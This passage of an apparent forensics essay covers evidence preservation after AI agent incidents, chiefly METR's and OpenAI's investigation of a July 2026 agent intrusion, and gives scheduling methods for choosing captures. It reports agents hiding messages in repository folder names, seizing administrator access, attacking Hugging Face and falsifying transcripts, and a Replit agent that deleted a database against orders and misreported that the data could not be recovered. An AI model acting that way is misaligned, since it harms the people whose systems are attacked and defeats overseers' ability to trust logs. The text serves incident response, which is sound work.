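It is less clear whether the first message board's messages survived. METR, citing OpenAI, writes that the switch to a new Artifactory on July 6 erased them all, but OpenAI's own report describes preserving the old server's storage the day before. Both can be true if the messages disappeared from the running system but survived in the preserved copy. OpenAI quotes a message from May 12, which could have come from that copy or from a transcript. METR saw only one transcript from before the switch, so the earlier messages were effectively unavailable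 to it whether or not they still existed.

It's also unclear whether anyone copied the memory or disks of the machines that the agents broke into at OpenAI. After the July 19 alert, OpenAI wiped and reinstalled those machines and began rebuilding the whole cluster, but it doesn't mention making copies first.

Delay also put the second message board at risk, because OpenAI didn't copy it until July 20, a week after the attack on Hugging Face ended. By then, agents had twice gained administrator access to Artifactory, which would have made it fairly easy to edit or delete messages. METR found some agents that tried this but none that succeeded. It considers major changes unlikely, but it had no transcripts from July 19, when agents had the most access.

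The surviving transcripts weren't fully reliable either. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of them, apparently only as small tests, while OpenAI reported that none of the falsification attempts it observed had affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Investigators should therefore check important actions against a record the agent couldn't write to, such as Hugging Face's platform logs.

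### Timestamps that METR had to reconstruct

The transcripts came with approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. OpenAI told METR that adding them would take too much time and computing power. OpenAI did look up exact times for 20 actions, so at least some of those times still existed.

METR estimated the rest. Agents sometimes saw the real time, for example when they ran a command that printed the date. METR used these moments as fixed points and spread the entries between them evenly:

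estimated time = earlier fixed point + (entries since then ÷ entries between the fixed points) × time between the fixed points

Suppose an agent sees the time at 10:00 and again at 10:30, with 60 entries in between. The formula places the 20th entry at 10:10. If the fifth entry was a download that took 20 minutes, the 20th really happened at about 10:23.

To test the method, METR hid about 139,000 known times one by one and estimated each from its neighbours. Half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds of the true time, and 99.8% were within five minutes. The worst was about nine hours off. Known times tend to cluster, so the test is weak evidence of the method's accuracy in long stretches without one, or at the beginnings and ends of transcripts.

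For the main events, the estimates agree well with OpenAI's records. METR puts the first successful reading of files on a Hugging Face server at around 04:40 UTC on July 11, and OpenAI has 04:38. For the first command run there, METR has around 16:00 and OpenAI 16:07. (The comparison isn't fully independent, because METR used both companies' timelines for some technical details.)

The companies' timelines agree less well on when agents took control of the outside sandbox. In noze's summary, Hugging Face reports that they were running commands there with full control from 04:01 UTC on July 9. OpenAI's first confirmed instance is at 11:34, more than seven hours later, but OpenAI may simply have had no earlier evidence. Hugging Face's logs came from the sandbox itself, so its time is probably more accurate.

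An error of a few minutes rarely matters in a five-day attack, but it could matter a great deal if investigators want to know which of two agents had an idea first, or whether an agent read a warning before it acted.

### Scope, redaction and volume

OpenAI limited METR's investigation to June 26 through July 13. This left out the first message board's early weeks and the agents' later attacks on OpenAI's own systems. The investigation's scope also excluded whether the agents had used the board to attack anyone else and how their behaviour had arisen in training.

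OpenAI's public table of key events has no entries between the morning of July 13 and July 19. Agents were active during that gap. METR mentions a later group that rediscovered the message board, and the copy of the board runs to July 19. Evidence from those days exists, but the public has seen little of it.

OpenAI also removed details from METR's report to protect its intellectual property, including how often containers reset and how large the agents' computing budgets were. METR's private version included more than 100 excerpts of raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, and METR paraphrased some of the others. METR says the redactions left out nothing important to its conclusions, except where its report notes otherwise. Readers can't check this, but they know that the investigators saw the originals.

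METR couldn't rerun the main model behind the attack to see whether it would behave the same way again, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. The weights still exist, so this evidence was inaccessible to METR rather than lost.

METR also had too much evidence to read in full. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so METR relied on AI agents to analyse them, using about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI. The agents made mistakes that the investigators sometimes took a while to notice. The agents also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and METR couldn't rule out that the model had misled the investigators.

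The investigators lost track of where some evidence came from. They could consult the transcripts only at OpenAI's offices, but did some of their writing elsewhere. In one footnote, METR says it no longer knows which agent wrote a passage of reasoning it describes. Recording each excerpt's transcript ID and position while reading would have prevented this.

### Messages in a package repository

A responder who followed either of the published orders of volatility could have missed the message board, because neither lists package repositories. AI Investigations comes closest, with a step for posts, sent emails and published code, but Artifactory was an internal server that OpenAI provided for a different purpose.

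The messages were even easier to miss because agents on the second board wrote them in folder names, which a copy of the files' contents alone would have left out. The agents also shared files by splitting them across hundreds or thousands of names. METR identified 5,855 such files and decoded 4,489. Most of the others were incomplete or corrupted, in some cases perhaps because the agent had stopped partway through.

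The agents also left material elsewhere, including in the outside storage account and in public datasets on Hugging Face. *Field Artifacts from the July 2026 Agent Intrusion*, by the security company HiddenLayer, analyses more than 500 items that the agent had placed in public repositories. Anyone could have collected these while they were online, without help from OpenAI or Hugging Face.

Such places are hard to list in advance because an agent can use almost any service that lets it write something another agent can read. It's more practical to list everything the agent had permission to write to, including caches and folder names, and to search its transcript for anything it wrote elsewhere.

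Leaving this material in place is risky. On July 19, agents running on a different model found credential material that earlier agents had left in Artifactory and used it to regain administrator access. Responders should copy such material and then promptly block access to the original.

### What nobody has explained

At about 01:30 UTC on July 12, a large share of the agents on the message board stopped at the same moment, including all 11 that METR had identified as the main coordinators of the attack. METR suspects that an outside process killed them, since they hadn't discussed running out of budget at that time. But METR didn't examine the ends of their transcripts, and OpenAI's report doesn't mention the event.

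The answer would help explain why the attack slowed down before Hugging Face cut off access. It might be in the logs of whatever system managed the containers. Such logs can be short-lived, so the answer may have been gone by the time METR arrived in late July. It's equally possible that someone at OpenAI could still look it up.

At 17:11 UTC on July 19, OpenAI's timeline records the deletion of containers and storage volumes that agents had created, followed by a clean-up. It doesn't record who did this. The agents may have been removing their own traces, since OpenAI's responders only began stopping the tests at 17:37, but an early response by staff would look the same in the table.

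### A mailbox and a database

In Summer Yue's case, the explanation is that an instruction was lost in compaction, and a leftover "be proactive" line may have contributed. This rests almost entirely on what she reconstructed afterwards. The public hasn't seen the compaction summary, which would show whether the instruction survived.

That summary may well have been in the transcript on her Mac mini, and stopping the agent wouldn't have deleted it. It is probably missing from the public record because nobody published the file, and Yue had no obligation to publish the contents of her mailbox.

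In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin described on X how Replit's coding agent had deleted a live database after he had told it not to change anything. The agent told him the data couldn't be restored, but Lemkin tried anyway and succeeded.

If he had believed the agent, he might have given up on data that was still there. The same mistake could ruin an investigation, since a responder who is told that the logs are gone may not look for them. Only checking with the service that holds the data, or trying to recover it, can show whether it still exists.

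The public evidence in Lemkin's case is mostly his posts and screenshots, including explanations the agent wrote after the deletion. The public record doesn't show whether Replit kept the agent's reasoning and commands from just before the deletion.

Saving this kind of evidence can take little effort. *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* describes a hacked server whose operator downloaded the attacker's working directory before cleaning the machine. The human attacker had been running Claude Code and Codex there, and the directory contained their full session logs, with the attacker's prompts and the models' reasoning.

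### What so few cases can show

These cases show that certain gaps can occur, but not how common they are. The cases became public because someone noticed the harm and chose to describe it. An incident would be much less likely to become public if all the evidence had disappeared.

The OpenAI case is also unusual because OpenAI both ran the agents and built the model, so it had the full reasoning and the weights, which most organisations that use agents would lack. It gave outside investigators access within two weeks and paid for their computing, but it also reviewed and redacted their report before publication. METR acknowledges that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions.

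The cases also don't show how useful the most volatile state would be to an investigation. Neither OpenAI nor METR describes recovering a KV cache or the memory of a harness process. METR could answer most of its questions from saved transcripts and messages, but no one knows what a copy of memory made on July 12 would have added.

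## What should be captured first when there is not time for everything?

Responders should choose the evidence that is most useful to the inquiry and that they can copy before it disappears, then start with whichever of those items will disappear soonest. They may need to skip the most volatile evidence, because copying it can take so long that more useful evidence disappears in the meantime.

### Capture as a scheduling problem

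Three numbers describe each item: how long it will last, how long it takes to capture and how much it is worth to the inquiry. They roughly match the volatility, effort and likely value that NIST tells investigators to weigh. NIST doesn't say how to combine them, but scheduling theory, the mathematics of fitting jobs into limited time, provides a method.

If some order finishes every job by its deadline, then doing the jobs in order of deadline does too. J. R. Jackson published this result in 1955, and it appears in *Elements of Scheduling* (Lenstra and Shmoys, 2020), a collection of textbook chapters. To see why it holds, suppose a responder plans to copy A just before B, although B will disappear sooner, and both copies would finish in time. If the responder swaps them, B finishes earlier, so it is still copied in time. A now finishes when B would have finished, which is before B disappears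 and therefore before A does. Repeated swaps put the whole plan in order of deadline without losing anything.

Working from the most volatile to the least is therefore the best possible rule when there is time for everything. When there isn't, it can fail badly. In this invented example, a single responder has three things to capture, and a partial copy is worth nothing:

| Item | Minutes to capture | Disappears at minute | Value |
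|---|---|---|---|
| Memory dump (a copy of the harness's memory) | 12 | 12 | 2 |
| Session export | 5 | 15 | 5 |
| Sandbox files | 10 | 20 | 4 |

A responder who strictly follows the order of volatility copies the memory first and finishes at minute 12, just in time. The session export would then finish at minute 17, two minutes too late. If the responder copied the sandbox files instead, that would finish at minute 22, also two minutes too late. The responder therefore saves only the memory dump, which has a value of 2.

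A responder who skips the memory dump finishes the export at minute 5 and the files at minute 15. The export and files are together worth 9, the highest possible total, because the memory dump would leave too little time for either of them.

The hard part is choosing which captures to give up. Jansen, Schumacher and Wambsganz (2026), in *Compressing the Lawler-Moore Dynamic Program for Weighted Tardy Jobs*, describe this kind of scheduling problem as NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case quickly. Incidents are small cases, though, and a short program can check all 4,096 possible combinations of twelve items. Jansen and colleagues also note that there is always a best plan that runs the on-time jobs in order of deadline, which for a capture is when the data will be lost. Volatility therefore still determines the order in which a responder makes the chosen captures,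 but not which ones to choose.

Lenstra and Shmoys include a simpler method, the Moore-Hodgson algorithm, that a responder can use on paper:

1. List the items in order of deadline.
2. Go down the list, adding up the capture times.
3. Whenever the total exceeds the deadline of the item just added, cross out the slowest item so far and subtract its time.

In the example, adding the session export brings the total to 17 minutes, but the export disappears at minute 15, so the responder crosses out the memory dump. The other two items then fit. This method always saves the largest possible number of items. It also saves the greatest value if quicker captures are worth at least as much as slower ones, as they are here. If the memory dump were worth 10, the method would still cross it out, which would be a mistake.

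Dehghantanha and Homayoun's rule is to take the most volatile reachable evidence first. This works well when the alternative is a model's weights, which will still be there tomorrow, but badly when the next item on the list is also about to disappear.

Some captures have to come before others. For example, a responder may need a sandbox's ID to download its files. Lenstra and Shmoys handle this by moving the earlier job's deadline forward:

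new deadline = the earlier of (its own deadline) and (the later job's deadline − the later job's duration)

If the files disappear at minute 20 and take 10 minutes to download, the responder needs the ID by minute 10, even if the record containing it will last for years.

This assumes that the responder knows the times exactly, which is rarely true in an incident. A memory dump is risky if it is due to finish in the same minute the memory disappears, so the sandbox files, which the responder can copy with five minutes to spare, are a much safer choice.

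### Extend deadlines, share the work and skip what nobody can do

The three captures take 27 minutes in total, so if all three items lasted longer than that, one responder could save everything in any order. It is therefore usually best to start with a quick step that makes the evidence last longer.

Once the agent can do no further harm, the responder in the example could proceed like this:

| Minutes | Action |
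|---|---|
| 0–1 | Start a script that keeps the sandbox alive |
| 1–6 | Export the session |
| 6–7 | Suspend the harness, which preserves its memory |
| 7–19 | Copy the memory |
| 19–29 | Copy the sandbox files |

The two extra minutes save an item the responder would otherwise lose. The responder exports before suspending the harness because a frozen harness can't export anything through its own interface. The script works on services with an idle timeout, such as OpenAI's Code Interpreter. If a sandbox stops on schedule regardless of activity, the responder has to copy the files before the memory or lose them.

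A second responder can help, but only if the captures don't have to share a machine. Brezinski and Killalea recommend collecting from several devices in parallel but working step by step on any one of them. If the session export comes from a web dashboard, one person can copy the memory while the other exports the session and copies the files, and they finish by minute 15 without extending any deadline. If the export and the memory dump both have to run on the harness's machine, they take 17 minutes one after the other and whichever goes last is lost, so a second person doesn't help unless the team can also extend a deadline.

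Responders should skip any capture that nobody present knows how to perform. If someone needs an hour to learn how to copy a process's memory, the memory may be gone before the copy is made. For the same reason, responders should skip accelerator memory in almost every incident.

Skipping evidence in the field is riskier than setting it aside in a laboratory, where investigators can return to it. *Exploring Usability and Legal Practice* (2026), a study of how German judicial users work with digital forensics, warns that decisions made on site may exclude evidence permanently. Responders should write down what they skipped and why, so that nobody later assumes it never existed.

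Few people will do these calculations well at 3 am. Brezinski and Killalea recommend procedures that leave as few decisions as possible to be made during collection, and that are tested and, if possible, automated. A rehearsal also measures how long each capture takes, which is the figure people are most likely to guess wrong.

### What an item is worth depends on the question

The values in the example suit an inquiry into what the agent did. They would differ if investigators mainly wanted to know why it acted or who had authorised it. SWGDE says that an investigation's needs and aims must drive the whole process, including what investigators acquire.

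The next table has the same capture times and deadlines but different invented values for each item and question. In this scenario, the harness saved no copies of its requests, so its memory may hold the only readable copy of the assembled context.

| Item | What did the agent do? | Why did it do it? | Who authorised it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory dump | 2 | 10 | 2 |
| Session export | 5 | 4 | 6 |
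| Sandbox files | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Best choice | Export and files (9) | Memory dump (10) | Export and files (7) |

For the second question, the memory dump has the highest value, but it may not contain the text investigators need, so they should multiply its value by the chance that it does. At 40%, the dump's value falls from 10 to 4, less than the 5 for the export and files together. The dump is the better choice only if the chance is above 50%, which is optimistic for a busy machine that overwrites its memory quickly.

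The sandbox files do little to answer the question of authority. The responder could better use those ten minutes to record the agent's permissions, its settings and the names of the people who set it up. The value of each item also depends on what the responder has already saved. If the export fails, the memory dump may become much more valuable, because nothing else contains the conversation.

Early on, responders often don't know which question will matter. AI Investigations gives five possible explanations for an incident: a malfunction, misuse or outside manipulation, an agent pursuing a goal nobody gave it, a mistake by the operator, and a report that is wrong. It advises responders to write down what evidence would tell these apart, but only in the second to fourth hours, after they have collected most of the evidence. Spending two minutes on this at the start would help them choose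 what to capture first. For instance, text the agent retrieved could show outside manipulation, and its permissions could show that the operator gave it too much access.

*The Role of Vehicles in Digital Forensic Investigations* (2026) proposes ranking evidence by relevance, accessibility, integrity and how well a source can corroborate others, as well as by volatility. Under this procedure, investigators exclude or delay a source if collecting it would be unsafe or unauthorised, or would change the vehicle's state too much. An agent's live session deserves similar caution because some ways of exporting it add text to the context.

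### An agent on a laptop

Suppose an agent runs on its owner's laptop, uses a remote model and does something harmful, which the owner notices within minutes. A reasonable sequence is:

1. Revoke the agent's access to outside accounts, suspend its process, plug in the charger and turn off sleep mode. A flat battery would erase the memory that the suspension was meant to preserve.
2. Take screenshots of the conversation and everything still visible in the terminal.
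3. Copy the process's memory, but only if someone present has done this before.
4. Copy the runtime logs and other temporary files, then the agent's whole folder, without restarting anything.
5. While the folder is copying, ask the model provider to preserve its records and write down what everyone remembers.
6. Save the outside services' logs, deleted items and any public posts.

The frozen memory can wait a few minutes, so an owner working alone could send the request to the provider earlier. Some evidence is probably gone even after such a quick response:

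| Probably gone | Automatic capture that would have saved it |
|---|---|
| Much of the assembled context from earlier requests | A harness that saves each request before sending it |
| The old wording of an instruction file that someone edited by hand | Software that saves a new version of the file after every change |
| The full reasoning of many commercial models | Logging by the provider; nothing on the laptop can do this |

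### An agent in a hosted sandbox with a remote model

In this example, a company runs the harness on its own server and rents the sandbox and the model. A responder arrives 10 minutes after the agent's last action, and the sandbox expires after 20 idle minutes.

1. Find the sandbox's ID and start the keep-alive script on another machine.
2. Revoke the agent's outside access and suspend the harness, which might otherwise delete the sandbox when the task ends.
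3. If the service accepts commands from customers, list the sandbox's running programs and open connections. Then block its internet access if possible.
4. Take a full snapshot. If the service doesn't offer one, download the files that exist nowhere else, such as notes, scripts and downloads.
5. Copy the harness's memory, its transcripts and any saved requests.
6. Ask the model provider to preserve the requests as its server assembled them, and save the network records and settings.

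Finished work, such as the agent's final report, can wait if the service has already saved it, as OpenAI's hosted sandboxes do at the end of each turn. Capturing it first may use up time needed for state that has not been saved.

| Probably gone | Automatic capture that would have saved it |
|---|---|
| The memory of programs that had already finished | A snapshot triggered by an alert while they were running |
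| A script that the agent downloaded, ran and deleted | A proxy that keeps a copy of each download |
| The whole sandbox, if the responder arrives after it expires | A harness that uploads the working files before each shutdown |

### An incident found a month later

When an incident comes to light weeks afterwards, the evidence that lasts minutes or hours is gone, and the remaining deadlines are retention periods:

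last safe day = date of the event + retention period − 1 day

Suppose an agent leaked confidential files on 3 November and an audit discovers the leak on 2 December. Any record of the event that is kept for only 30 days could disappear the next day, so the responder has as little time, relative to the work involved, as in the other two cases.

Sources that seem separate may also expire at about the same time. Anthropic lists a standard retention period of 30 days for commercial users' data on its servers, the same as Claude Code's default for local transcripts. AI Investigations gives roughly the same figure for deleted email.

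1. Copy the transcripts from every computer the agent may have used, without opening the agent.
2. Ask the model provider and other services the same day to preserve their records, and save any deleted email.
3. Export old versions of the agent's memory, starting with those that expire soonest.
4. Look for backups from around the date of the incident. NIST notes that regular backups let investigators see a system as it was at a particular time.
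5. Collect audit logs, payment records and other evidence that will last for months.
6. Record the current model version and settings, labelled with the date of capture and not the date of the incident.
7. Interview the people involved and ask what each recollection is based on.

If there are too many computers to copy in a day, the company can lengthen the retention period first. Willison (2025) explains how to do this for Claude Code with one line in a settings file, where a value of 99,999 days delays deletion by 274 years. The change must reach each computer before someone next opens Claude Code there.

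| Probably gone | Automatic capture that would have saved it |
|---|---|
| The assembled context, the harness's memory and the sandbox | Saved requests and working files, kept for longer than the gap between audits |
| Short-lived runtime logs | Copies on a central log server |
| The exact memories the agent had that day | Dated snapshots of the memory store |
| Proof of which model version was running | A version record confirmed by the provider |

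The last item is the hardest to arrange. A harness can save the version name the provider reports, but can't check that it is correct. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call for "model version attestation", a verifiable record that links an action to the exact model and settings behind it. They consider this a missing capability, so most companies can't simply turn it on.

### Does continuous logging make the order unnecessary?

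If a harness saves every request and uploads the sandbox's files before shutdown, most of the urgency disappears, at least for the text an agent reads and writes. Logging extends the deadline for collecting that text from minutes to weeks or months. An organisation that can do this should prefer it to training people to capture memory under pressure.

Logging covers only what someone decided to record. It usually leaves out the memory of running programs, the permissions page at an outside service and whatever the agent wrote in an unexpected place. Turning on logging after an incident won't capture the incident itself, and NIST warns that doing so can alter evidence and alert an attacker. Logs also expire, so someone who discovers a problem shortly before they are deleted still has to decide what to save first.

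Storage is cheap for text and expensive for memory. Willison's collection of Claude Code transcripts came to 379 MB, which would fit easily on any phone. Saving every assembled context takes more space because each request repeats most of the previous one. If an agent makes n requests and each adds a tokens, the total is:

tokens saved = a × n × (n + 1) ÷ 2

An agent that makes 200 requests and adds 500 tokens each time ends with a context of 100,000 tokens, or about 400 KB of plain text. Saving the full context at every request takes about 40 MB, a hundred times as much. A company with 1,000 such sessions a day would store 40 GB a day, which is affordable. It could save most of that space by storing only the new text each time, plus a complete copy whenever compaction or another change rewrites the earlier part.

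According to Real Python's *OpenAI Code Interpreter*, OpenAI's containers come with 1 to 64 GB of memory. One full memory image from each of the company's 1,000 sessions could therefore take 1 to 64 TB a day before compression. It makes more sense to log text continuously and save memory only when an alert triggers it or a responder requests it.

Keeping a complete record of an agent's contexts raises privacy problems that are more serious than the cost of storage. If the agent manages a mailbox, the record would include every message it read from people who never agreed to be logged. It would also contain any passwords the agent had read or printed, as Anthropic warns about Claude Code's transcripts. A central archive of these transcripts would be valuable to a thief and hard to justify for an agent that only books meeting rooms.

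Saving an agent's context is comparable to keystroke monitoring, which NIST says can produce a valuable record but may violate users' privacy unless the organisation has told them about it. Most organisations use keystroke monitoring only when they already suspect an incident. Brezinski and Killalea also say that evidence collection must not give people access to information they wouldn't normally see. An organisation could encrypt its saved contexts, require two people to approve access, and keep them for longer only when the agent can do serious damage.

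No retention period satisfies everyone. Keeping full contexts for a week protects privacy better than keeping them for four months, but doesn't help with an incident found in a quarterly audit. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call readiness only part of the solution and consider adoption the harder problem, because most organisations won't use logging until it is cheap and on by default. The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to record events automatically once those rules apply, but many agents won't count as high-risk. If an agent's owner never turned on logging, the responder still has to choose what to save in the first 20 minutes.
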